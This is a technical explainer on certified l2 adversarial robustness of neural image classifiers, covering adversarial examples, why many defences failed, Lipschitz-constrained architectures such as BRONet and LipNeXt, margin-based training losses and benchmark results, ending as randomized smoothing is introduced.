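# Certified adversarial robustness of neural networks under l2 perturbations: methods, evidence and use in assurance

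## What does it mean to certify a prediction as robust?

Certifying a classifier's prediction as robust means proving that no change to the input below a stated size can alter the prediction. The proof, called a certificate, is computed for one input and one network. Certified adversarial robustness is the branch of machine learning that seeks such proofs. A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. A small, deliberately chosen change to the photograph, often too faint to see, can make most neural networks assign it to the wrong class. An l2 certificate measures the size of a change by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every number in the input.

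A computer represents an image as a list of numbers, x. A neural network f turns x into one score per class, and the prediction F(x) is the class with the highest score. The margin is the highest score minus the second highest. It is zero where two classes tie for the highest score, and these points form the decision boundary. An attacker tries to push x across this boundary.

### Adversarial examples and broken defences

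Two groups found the weakness independently. Biggio, Corona and colleagues treated it as a security problem in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). Their attacker wants to get a malicious file past a detector but can alter the file only within a maximum distance. They attacked by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. On handwritten digits, the method altered a "3" until the classifier labelled it a "7". Against detectors of malicious PDF files, where the attacker could only add keywords, adding five to ten almost always got a file past a linear classifier.

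Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial example". They searched for the smallest l2 change that would move an image into a chosen wrong class, and found one that was hard to see for every network and sample they tried. Robustness to random noise did not imply robustness to these changes. On digits with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

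Most of the defences that followed failed. Their inventors usually tested them with known attacks and reported the accuracy under attack, the share of test inputs that the classifier still got right. Most of those attacks follow gradients, so a defence could score well by making the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Biggio and colleagues had already seen something similar. Neural networks looked more robust than their other detectors because the networks' score was nearly flat in places, which stalled the attack's gradient descent. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They broke six of these completely and one in part.

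By 2020 nearly every new defence came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented all thirteen published defences they picked, using tools already in the literature. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The classifier had kept 62% accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used battery of attacks, when each colour value could move by at most 8 of 255 levels. Its accuracy fell to 11% when they ran a longer attack, averaged over the defence's internal randomness and bypassed the one component that masked the gradients.

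Adversarial training is the main exception. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Stronger attacks later broke an early version, which trained against a quick one-step attack. The version that Madry and colleagues published in 2018 trains against an attack that takes many gradient steps, and when Athalye and colleagues tested it, their attacks did not invalidate the claims made for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training as empirically robust, though it scales poorly with model size, does not carry over to other kinds of perturbation and reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs. A defence without a proof can therefore still be useful, but the case for adversarial training rests on nobody having found a good enough attack. Athalye and colleagues observe that a defender has to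 show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful one refutes the defence.

*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) offered one of the first ways to end the arms race between attacks and defenses. It presented a small network for classifying handwritten digits, with an error of 4.2% on unaltered test digits, and a proof that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could raise that error above 35%. This bound was much higher than the ordinary error, but it also applied to attacks that nobody had invented yet.

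### Robustness and the proof of it

The l2 ball of radius ε around x is the set of all inputs x′ whose Euclidean distance from x, written ‖x′ − x‖₂, is at most ε. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, call a classifier F ε-locally robust at x if

for every x′: ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε implies F(x′) = F(x).

The property is local because it concerns one input and its surroundings. Its threat model, the assumptions about what an attacker can change and by how much, restricts only the size of the change. The attacker may know every weight in the network and use any algorithm, as long as the altered input stays within l2 distance ε of the original. The definition doesn't refer to the true label, so a wrong prediction can still be robust.

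Robustness is a property of a network, and certification is a proof of that property. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* that robustness and certifiability can each occur without the other. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool even if there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because a formula gives the distance from an input to the decision boundary, but the classifier is still fragile if that distance is tiny.

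A linear example also shows how certifiers differ. Suppose an input consists of two numbers and the classifier picks one of two classes by the sign of g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b. Moving x by a distance d changes g by at most 5d, because √(3² + 4²) = 5. If g(x) = 1, the boundary is therefore at distance 1/5 = 0.2. A cruder program might bound the rate of change by 3 + 4 = 7, which is valid but loose, and return 1/7, or about 0.14. Both numbers are certified radii, meaning lower bounds on the distance to the nearest input that the classifier treats differently. But at ε = 0.18, the cruder program cannot certify the input, even though the input is robust.

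A certifier is sound if it never certifies a non-robust input, and complete if it certifies every robust input. Both programs are sound, but only the exact one is complete. A certificate from an unsound certifier does not prove that the input is robust. A sound but incomplete certifier fails to certify some robust inputs, which researchers mostly accept for large networks because exact answers take too much computation. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a systematic review of the field, points out that a missing certificate can therefore mean either that the input is not robust or that the method is too loose to prove that it is. The review also includes probabilistic certifiers, which may wrongly certify a non-robust input, but only with a small probability fixed in advance, such as 0.1%.

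### From single inputs to a test set

A certificate covers one input, so researchers summarise a network by counting certificates over a test set. The certified rate at ε is the share of inputs with a certified radius of at least ε, whether or not the prediction is right. This makes the rate easy to inflate. A program that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image has a certified rate of 100% at any radius, but an accuracy of 10%.

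Certified accuracy avoids this by counting only the inputs that the network both classifies correctly and certifies at ε. Leino and colleagues call the same quantity verified-robust accuracy, and Brau and colleagues call it certified robust accuracy. It is defined for a given radius and falls as the radius grows. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports results for a classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classifier's clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) was 57%, and its certified accuracy was 37% at radius 1 and 19% at radius 2.

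True robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly and on which it is in fact robust at ε, provably or not. For large networks nobody can compute it directly, but it is possible to trap it between two numbers that are computable:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Li and colleagues treat robustness as the problem of finding the smallest margin by which the true class leads any rival, over all points in the ball. If that minimum is above zero, the prediction is correct and robust. A sound certifier that works this way computes a lower bound on the minimum, so if the bound is positive, the minimum is too. Every input that counts towards certified accuracy therefore counts towards true robust accuracy. An attack tests particular points in the ball, where the margin is always at or above the minimum. If the minimum is positive, the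 attack must fail, so every truly robust and correct input survives.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, 620 survive the attacks and 450 are both correctly classified and certified. True robust accuracy on those 1,000 images is therefore between 45% and 62%. A better attack might succeed on some of the 170 images that survive without a certificate, and a tighter proof might certify others, but the two totals can't be used to work out how many of each there are.

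The ordering holds only for the same network, test images, norm and radius, and only if the certifier is sound and the attack stays inside the ball. An attack can leave the ball by mistake. The first version of the evaluation by Zhang and colleagues ran several attack stages in a row and measured each stage's limit from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so the perturbations could grow to ten times the permitted size. An attack with that fault can produce an accuracy below the true robust accuracy, which makes a defence look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error, and the 11% comes from the corrected attack. They now recommend saving the final images and checking them with a separate program.

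### Why "global" robustness includes abstaining

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) write in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, "No useful classifier can be robust everywhere". Any classifier that uses at least two classes has a boundary between them, and a tiny perturbation can change the class of an input right next to that boundary.

Leino and colleagues avoid this by adding an output, ⊥, for "no prediction". Their classifier is ε-globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class or at least one of them receives ⊥. In effect, the classifier abstains in a strip at least ε wide between any two classes. One way to build such a classifier is to release a prediction only when a certifier has proved local robustness at radius ε/2. If two inputs within ε of each other both pass, their midpoint is within ε/2 of each. The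 midpoint must then share the class of both, so the two inputs have the same class.

A classifier that always abstains also satisfies the definition, which is why the networks are judged by certified accuracy. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed meaning of robustness, and one definition it lists limits how far each output may vary across all inputs at once. Work on l2 certificates usually uses the definition that allows abstention. For inputs near the decision boundary, that definition guarantees only that the classifier will abstain.

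### How large the ball is

A radius such as 36/255 is easier to interpret as a change to an image. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 to get numbers between 0 and 1. A radius of 36/255, about 0.141, is therefore a Euclidean length of 36 grey levels. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Within this radius, an attacker can change a single number by up to 36 levels, or change every number by up to 36/√3,072, about 0.65 of a level.

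| Image | Radius ε | Numbers in the image | Change if only one number moves | Change if all move equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 3,072 | 36 levels | 0.65 of a level |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 3,072 | 127.5 levels | 2.3 levels |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 1 | 150,528 | 255 levels | 0.66 of a level |

A perturbation of a given l2 length can be spread over few or many pixels. For radius 1, Cohen and colleagues give the examples of ten pixels changed by 80 levels, 100 by 25, or 1,000 by 8. They count each colour value as a pixel. An attacker who changes all three values of one pixel equally can change each by about 147 levels at this radius. Stored images hold only whole levels, so an attacker who has to save a CIFAR-10 image and stay within radius 36/255 can change at most 36² = 1,296 of its colour values, by one level each.

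If a perturbation is spread evenly over the image, ε = 1 on ImageNet changes each number by almost the same amount as ε = 36/255 on CIFAR-10, although the radius is seven times larger. Comparing radii across image sizes is therefore misleading. The kind of image also matters. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, Leino and colleagues certify 63% of test images correctly at ε = 1.58, which allows a change of about 14 levels in every pixel.

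These balls are small compared with changes that people fail to notice. The adversarial photographs that Szegedy and colleagues made for an ImageNet network had an average distortion of 0.0065 per pixel value, which is less than two grey levels. On a 224 × 224 image, this is an l2 length of about 2.5, so a certificate at ε = 1 would not cover a typical change of this kind.

### Three routes to a certificate

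One method bounds how fast the network's scores can change as the input moves, then uses that bound to convert the margin between the top two scores into a distance within which the prediction cannot change. Szegedy and colleagues had already noted that small enough bounds rule out adversarial examples. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input, takes a majority vote, and uses the size of the majority to derive a radius that holds with high probability. Verification takes a given network and uses optimisation or logical search to prove that no point in the ball changes the prediction, or to find one that does.

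## How does a bound on sensitivity give a certificate, and how are such networks trained?

Bounding how fast a network's scores can change means bounding their Lipschitz constant, the most a function's output can change per unit of change in its input. If the scores f have Lipschitz constant L under the l2 norm, then for any two inputs x and x′

‖f(x′) − f(x)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x′ − x‖₂.

For a network with a known L, certifying an input takes one ordinary run and a single division.

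### From margin to radius

Suppose the network ranks class a first, and let b be any other class. A perturbation δ lowers a's score by some amount u and raises b's score by some amount v. The prediction can switch to b only if u + v is at least as large as the gap between the two scores. The Lipschitz bound limits the length of the whole list of score changes, so √(u² + v²) ≤ L‖δ‖₂. Within that limit, u + v is largest when the two changes are equal, at L‖δ‖₂/√2 each, and their sum is then √2 L‖δ‖₂. No rival can overtake class a while this sum is smaller than the margin, so the certified radius is

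margin / (√2 L).

The prediction cannot change at any distance shorter than this, but two classes could tie at exactly this distance. Brau and colleagues give the same theorem for other norms, with a different root of 2 in place of √2.

They also compare two classifiers around a CIFAR-10 image. One has L = 1 and a margin of 0.34, which gives a certified radius of 0.34/√2, or about 0.24. The other is a ResNet-56, a standard image network with 56 layers, trained with no limit on L. Its margin is 10.2, thirty times larger, but falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so even a perfect certifier could not certify this input beyond that distance. The margin shrinks at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least 146/√2, or about 103.

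A large margin alone is therefore not evidence of robustness. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the margin and L by ten, but leaves the predictions and the radius unchanged. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about temperature scaling, a common method that divides all of a network's scores by one number to correct its confidence. Requiring L = 1 also rules out no predictions in principle, because dividing the scores of any L-Lipschitz network by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network that classifies every input the same way.

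Even when L is exact, the certificate can be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary. With two classes, let g be the difference between their scores, scaled so that g has Lipschitz constant 1. Then the certificate |g(x)| is at most the distance from x to the boundary, and equals it only if |g| falls at a rate of 1 all the way there. Brau and colleagues describe classifiers designed to have this property, for which the certificate equals the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation.

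### Why the product of layer norms is loose

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a network is NP-hard, so for large networks researchers use an upper bound. The usual method treats the network as a chain of layers and multiplies their Lipschitz constants. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, and its constant is the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. ReLU, the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero, has constant 1, so the bound for an ordinary feed-forward ReLU network is the product of the spectral norms of its weight matrices.

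The product of the layers' spectral norms can be far larger than the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer halves the first and doubles the second. Each layer has spectral norm 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. With ten such pairs in a row, the product is 4¹⁰, about a million, while the true constant is still 1. The product is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most is mapped to the direction that the next layer stretches most, which is not generally the case in a trained network.

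Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the bound grow even faster. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, give the standard bound for such a block, x + φ(x), as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of φ. If that constant is 1, each block doubles the bound, and fifty blocks raise it to about 10¹⁵.

Orthogonal matrices avoid the problem. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix, and such a matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Because it stretches no direction more than any other, misalignment cannot arise, and the product of the norms of a stack of orthogonal matrices equals the norm of the whole stack. Most certified networks use either orthogonal layers or the wider class of 1-Lipschitz layers, which may shrink vectors but never stretch them. Any stack of these layers has L ≤ 1 without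 further calculation. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) note in *LipNeXt* that several kinds of layer that are free to shrink their input become nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

### Penalties, parameterizations and moves along a surface

The mildest way to impose the constraint is to add a penalty to the training loss. Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, penalise the squared entries of WᵀW − I. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty alone multiplies each singular value s of W (the stretch factor along one of its main directions) by 1 + (1 − s²)/2. A singular value of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But during training, each step on the classification loss moves W away from orthogonality again, and Brau and colleagues point out that repeating the correction until it converges would take too much computation. The weights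 therefore end up close to orthogonal, with no strict limit on L.

Other penalty methods leave the weights unconstrained and measure each layer's spectral norm. GloRo, the training method Leino and colleagues published with their definition of global robustness, and LiResNet, the network in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023), estimate this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix until its growth rate settles. The loss includes this estimate, so training favors small values. Because power iteration approaches the true norm from below, stopping too early can make a certificate false.

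A parameterization builds the constraint into the layer. The optimiser adjusts an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into a weight matrix that satisfies the constraint whatever θ is. The Cayley map is a well-known example. It first forms A = θ − θᵀ, which makes Aᵀ = −A, and then computes

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

If θ has rows (3, 0.7) and (0.2, −1), the diagonal cancels and A has rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0). The formula then gives W with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation by about 53 degrees. W maps (5, 0) to (3, 4), which also has length 5. W is orthogonal for any θ, because Aᵀ = −A makes Wᵀ equal to (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and the factors in WᵀW cancel to leave the identity.

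Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley map cannot produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1, meaning those that exactly reverse some direction. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) build their BRO layer entirely from such matrices. Their formula, W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. V can be tall and narrow, which saves memory, and the formula needs no iterative approximation. A single BRO layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix either.

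Image networks mostly use convolutions, which slide a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image. Making the kernel orthogonal does not make the convolution orthogonal. The Cayley and BRO layers therefore work on the Fourier transform of the image, where a convolution splits into one small matrix multiplication per frequency, and apply their formula to each matrix. The resulting convolution is orthogonal, but each layer needs two Fourier transforms and arithmetic with complex numbers.

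SLL, a layer that Araujo and colleagues published in 2023, has a skip connection and is still 1-Lipschitz. In the form that Brau and colleagues give, it computes

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹σ(θᵀx + b),

where σ is ReLU and D is a diagonal matrix whose i-th entry is the sum of the absolute values in row i of θᵀθ. In the simplest case θ is a single column. Let θ be (1, 1) and b be 0, so that D is the single number 2. For the point (2, 1), θᵀx is 3, and the layer returns (2, 1) − 3 × (1, 1) = (−1, −2). For the point (−1, −2), θᵀx is −3, ReLU turns this into zero, and the point stays where it is. The layer folds the plane along the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so that each point on one side lands on its mirror image. Folding a sheet of paper cannot move two points on it further apart, so the constant is 1. The general bound for skip connections would give 3.

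With several columns, dividing by D keeps the folds from adding up to a stretch. Let u be the difference between two inputs, v = θᵀu, and s the difference between the two outputs of ReLU. The squared distance between the layer's outputs is

‖u‖² − 4 Σ vᵢsᵢ/Dᵢ + 4‖θD⁻¹s‖².

ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so vᵢsᵢ ≥ sᵢ². The row sums in D ensure that the last term is at most 4 Σ sᵢ²/Dᵢ. The last term therefore never exceeds the amount the middle term subtracts, so the outputs are no further apart than the inputs.

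The optimiser can also enforce the orthogonality constraint. The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface within the space of all matrices, and an ordinary gradient step leaves that surface. Manifold optimisation projects the gradient onto the directions that run along the surface, then updates W by multiplying it by the exponential of a matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. That exponential is always orthogonal, and so is its product with W. The trained network contains the orthogonal matrices themselves, so no formula is needed to compute them. Until recently the method had two drawbacks for certification. The matrix exponential takes a lot of computation, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent step for convolution kernels.

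### Activations that preserve length

ReLU never stretches a vector, but it often shrinks one. For example, it turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. Over many layers, this shrinking makes the scores change much more slowly than the bound of 1 allows, so the certificates understate the true distances. The usual replacement, MaxMin, takes numbers in pairs and puts the larger one first, so both (3, −4) and (−4, 3) become (3, −4). Because MaxMin only reorders the numbers, it preserves the vector's length, and gradients also keep their length when passing back through the network during training.

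GroupSort extends the idea to larger groups. Anil, Lucas and Grosse, who introduced it in 2019, proved that norm-constrained networks with GroupSort can approximate any Lipschitz function, whereas norm-constrained ReLU networks cannot represent even the absolute value while preserving the gradient's length. Brau and colleagues caution that the approximation theorem uses a different norm and does not carry over directly to l2. They also cite a 2025 proof by Murari and colleagues that 1-Lipschitz networks with skip connections and ReLU can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function on a closed, bounded region. The folding example suggests why a skip connection helps. The layer is the identity on one side of the fold and a reflection on the other, and both preserve length.

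### A separate constant for each input

A global Lipschitz constant must hold for all pairs of inputs, however far apart, but a certificate at radius ε needs only a local constant that holds inside the ball of that radius around x. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) computes a local constant by finding neurons whose output cannot change under the perturbation.

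Suppose one neuron multiplies a coordinate by 10 and another multiplies a different coordinate by 1, so the spectral norm of the layer is 10. If the first neuron's value at x is −5, a perturbation of length 0.2 can raise it only to −3. ReLU then outputs zero everywhere in the ball, so the neuron can be removed, which lowers the norm to 1. Huang and colleagues find such neurons by computing upper and lower limits for every number in the network, layer by layer. They then delete the matching rows and columns from the weight matrices, which never increases a spectral norm. They also give ReLU an upper limit, learned in training, beyond which its output is constant too. Training with these limits let them delete more than 45% of the rows and columns.

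The method certified 54.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly at a radius of 36/255 with ReLU and 60.7% with MaxMin, more than any comparable method at the time. However, it has to recompute the norms of the reduced matrices for every input, and later networks with a single global constant passed 70% at the same radius.

### Why standard attention has no finite constant

Transformers, the networks behind language models and many image models, rely on attention. Their input is a list of tokens, such as words or image patches. For each token, attention outputs a weighted average over all tokens, with weights that depend on products of pairs of tokens. These products make the output more sensitive as the values in the input grow.

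An attention layer with all its weights set to 1 has no finite L that covers all inputs. If three tokens have the values 0, t and −t, the output for the first token changes at a rate of (2t² + 1)/3 as that token moves away from 0. This rate is 1 for t = 1 and 67 for t = 10, and it grows without limit as t increases.

Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite constant does exist for actual images. Luo and colleagues review several bounds for attention on inputs inside a ball. One of them grows with the square of the input's length and with n(n + 1), where n is the number of tokens. For an image cut into 196 patches, n(n + 1) is 38,612. Dividing a certified radius by a number that large for every attention layer leaves it close to zero.

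Replacing the products with squared distances makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound still gets worse as the number of tokens grows. *LipShiFT* (2025) therefore drops attention and mixes information between patches by shifting some features from one patch to the next. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* tested several transformers built only from Lipschitz parts on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and none did better than LiResNet, a convolutional network. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

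### Training for a large margin

A 1-Lipschitz network trained without regard to the margin gives valid certificates with radii close to zero. For an input to count towards certified accuracy at ε, the true class's logit must exceed every other logit by more than √2 Lε. With L = 1, the required margin is 0.20 at ε = 36/255 and 0.60 at ε = 108/255.

The hinge loss based on this threshold is max(0, √2 Lε − M), where M is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. The image with a margin of 0.34 has zero loss at ε = 36/255 and a loss of 0.26 at ε = 108/255. Most networks instead use a variant of cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true class. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues added √2 Lε to the score of every wrong class before this conversion, so the network trains as if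 the attacker had already used the whole budget. Subtracting the same offset from the true class's score has an identical effect. Prach and Lampert later made the offset adjustable and divided the scores by a temperature t.

The temperature matters because the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network are close together. With two classes, a margin of 0.34 gives the leading class a probability of only 58%, so a larger margin would still reduce the loss considerably, even on easy images. Dividing the scores by t = 0.1 raises the probability to 97%, and a larger margin then reduces the loss very little. A higher temperature therefore tends to give larger radii but lower clean accuracy.

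Training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature t is equivalent to training a network with L = 1/t at the ordinary temperature. Chiron and colleagues varied L directly in networks of the same design on CIFAR-10:

| L during training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% |

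As L increases, clean accuracy keeps rising, but certified accuracy peaks and then falls sharply. At L = 1 the network misclassifies so many images that it has few correct predictions to certify. At L = 128 nearly all its correct predictions have certified radii below 36/255. The LiST method adjusts L during training until the network's confidence matches its accuracy, and an offset in the loss then shifts the balance towards robustness. With an offset of 3, it reached 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy. LiST is newer than LipNeXt, but it is designed for well-calibrated confidence, and its certified accuracy at this radius is about ten percentage points lower.

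GloRo turns certification into a classification problem by adding an abstention class ⊥, whose score is the runner-up's score plus √2 Lε. It then trains the network with ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥. If the top two scores are 2.00 and 1.66 and L = 1, then ⊥ scores 1.86 at ε = 36/255, which is below the top score, so the network keeps its prediction. At ε = 108/255, ⊥ scores 2.26 and the network abstains. The top class scores higher than ⊥ exactly when the certificate holds, so training the network to score the true class highest also trains it to be certifiable at ε.

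EMMA, the loss introduced with LiResNet, adjusts the wrong classes' scores as training proceeds, whereas earlier losses used one fixed offset for all of them. Lai and colleagues describe this as changing all the wrong classes' scores before the cross-entropy. Brau and colleagues emphasise that EMMA requires a large radius against the wrong class that is close to the current image.

Lai and colleagues argue that such losses should not ask for a large margin everywhere. They prove a lower bound on the average margin loss over the training set that is higher for function classes of low complexity, and a small L limits that complexity. A Lipschitz network therefore has a limited amount of margin to distribute, and a loss that rewards ever larger margins spends some of it on images that are already safe. Their logit annealing loss is

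−T(1 − p)^β log p,

where p is the probability of the true class after the offset and the temperature T. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss on images with a comfortable margin. With β = 2, for example, it is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0025 at p = 0.95. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the median certified radius was 0.258 with plain cross-entropy and 0.284 with logit annealing. An earlier loss that rewards margin without limit reached 0.275, with a wider spread.

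Whether the loss helps depends on the data. Lai and colleagues combined it with the BRO layer in a network called BRONet. On ImageNet, the loss raised BRONet's certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 17.5% to 19.6%. On CIFAR-10 without extra images, the loss lowered certified accuracy from 43.0% to 42.5%, and from 42.7% to 40.7% in a smaller version of the network.

### What generated images add

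The largest gains on CIFAR-10 in recent years came from more data. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can supply extra training images. Adding 4 million raised BRONet's certified accuracy from 70.6% to 78.3% at 36/255 and from 42.5% to 54.5% at 108/255. Clean accuracy rose from 81.6% to 87.2%. On ImageNet, 2 million generated images had a smaller effect, raising certified accuracy at 36/255 from 37.6% to 40.7%.

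The choice of layer matters less. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of convolutional layer into the same architecture and trained each with the same loss and generated images. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The lowest figure was for the LOT layer, which uses so much memory that the network could include only two of them instead of twelve. On ImageNet without generated images, they built BRONet up from LiResNet one change at a time. Changing the loss added 1.3 points to certified accuracy at 36/255, changing the architecture added 0.5, and switching to the BRO layer added another 0.5.

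Additional data has diminishing returns. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert on CIFAR-10, in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points to certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so adding 4 million generated images is more than six doublings and would add about 30 points at that rate. BRONet gained between 8 and 12 points, depending on the radius, so generated images apparently help less than that rate predicts.

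### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to make Lipschitz networks much larger. Earlier networks were mostly small, and their gains levelled off quickly as they grew. LipNeXt trains its orthogonal matrices by manifold optimisation and has no convolutions, which removes both obstacles to that method.

Hu and colleagues avoid computing full matrix exponentials by taking advantage of the small steps with which large networks train. For a small matrix A, the first terms of the series I + A + A²/2 + … approximate the exponential accurately, and the program adds more terms when A is larger. The small errors accumulate, so the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

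The network uses shifts instead of convolutions. At each location it stores a list of numbers, called channels. A block rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, moves a quarter of them by one location (a sixteenth in each of four directions), and reverses the rotation. It then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Hu and colleagues prove that if a convolution treats each channel separately and wraps around at the image's edges, it preserves length only when it is a shift, up to a sign, meaning that its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Without any shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%, because the network could no longer relate neighbouring locations. Shifting all the channels also reduced accuracy, to 67.4%.

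The table compares LipNeXt with earlier networks on CIFAR-10. AOL is an almost-orthogonal layer that rescales its weights by row sums similar to those in SLL.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
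| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

Without generated images, the larger LipNeXt is more accurate than the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255, but less accurate at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL and SLL both beat LipNeXt at 108/255 in this setting, but their clean accuracy is at least eight points lower. With generated images, LipNeXt has the highest accuracy in every column. Doubling its size from 256 to 512 million parameters then mainly improves clean accuracy, which rises by 4.5 points, compared with 0.9 points at 108/255.

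On ImageNet, a LipNeXt with 2 billion parameters reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255. BRONet had reached 40.7% certified accuracy with 86 million parameters, but it trained on generated images as well, which LipNeXt did not use here. Without them, BRONet's certified accuracy is 3.6 points below LipNeXt's. LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. A version with 1 billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on a machine with eight H100 processors, while BRONet took 10.5, partly because LipNeXt can use 16-bit numbers and BRONet needs complex arithmetic at higher precision.

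To measure the effect of size, Hu and colleagues trained further versions on 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and certified them at ε = 1. With 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 2,048 and then to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 26.2% and 30.0%. Each doubling quadruples the number of parameters, and the gains had not begun to shrink. Added depth had less effect. At a width of 2,048, certified accuracy rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64, and was 26.8% with 128. Among networks with 1 billion parameters, 32 layers worked best, but all the combinations of depth and width they tried were within 1.4 points of each other.

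On all 1,000 classes, a separately trained LipNeXt certified 22.4% of images at ε = 1, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. Training for this larger radius reduced clean accuracy to 41.0%, from 57.0% for the model trained for ε = 36/255. LipNeXt's 22.4% is still well below the 37% that Cohen and colleagues' probabilistic certificates reached at ε = 1.

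## How does averaging over random noise give a certificate?

Randomized smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over the network's predictions on many noisy copies of it. This bounds sensitivity to changes in the input without restricting the network. Nearby inputs have almost the same distribution of noisy copies, so the vote shares change slowly as the input moves, even if the network's output changes abruptly.

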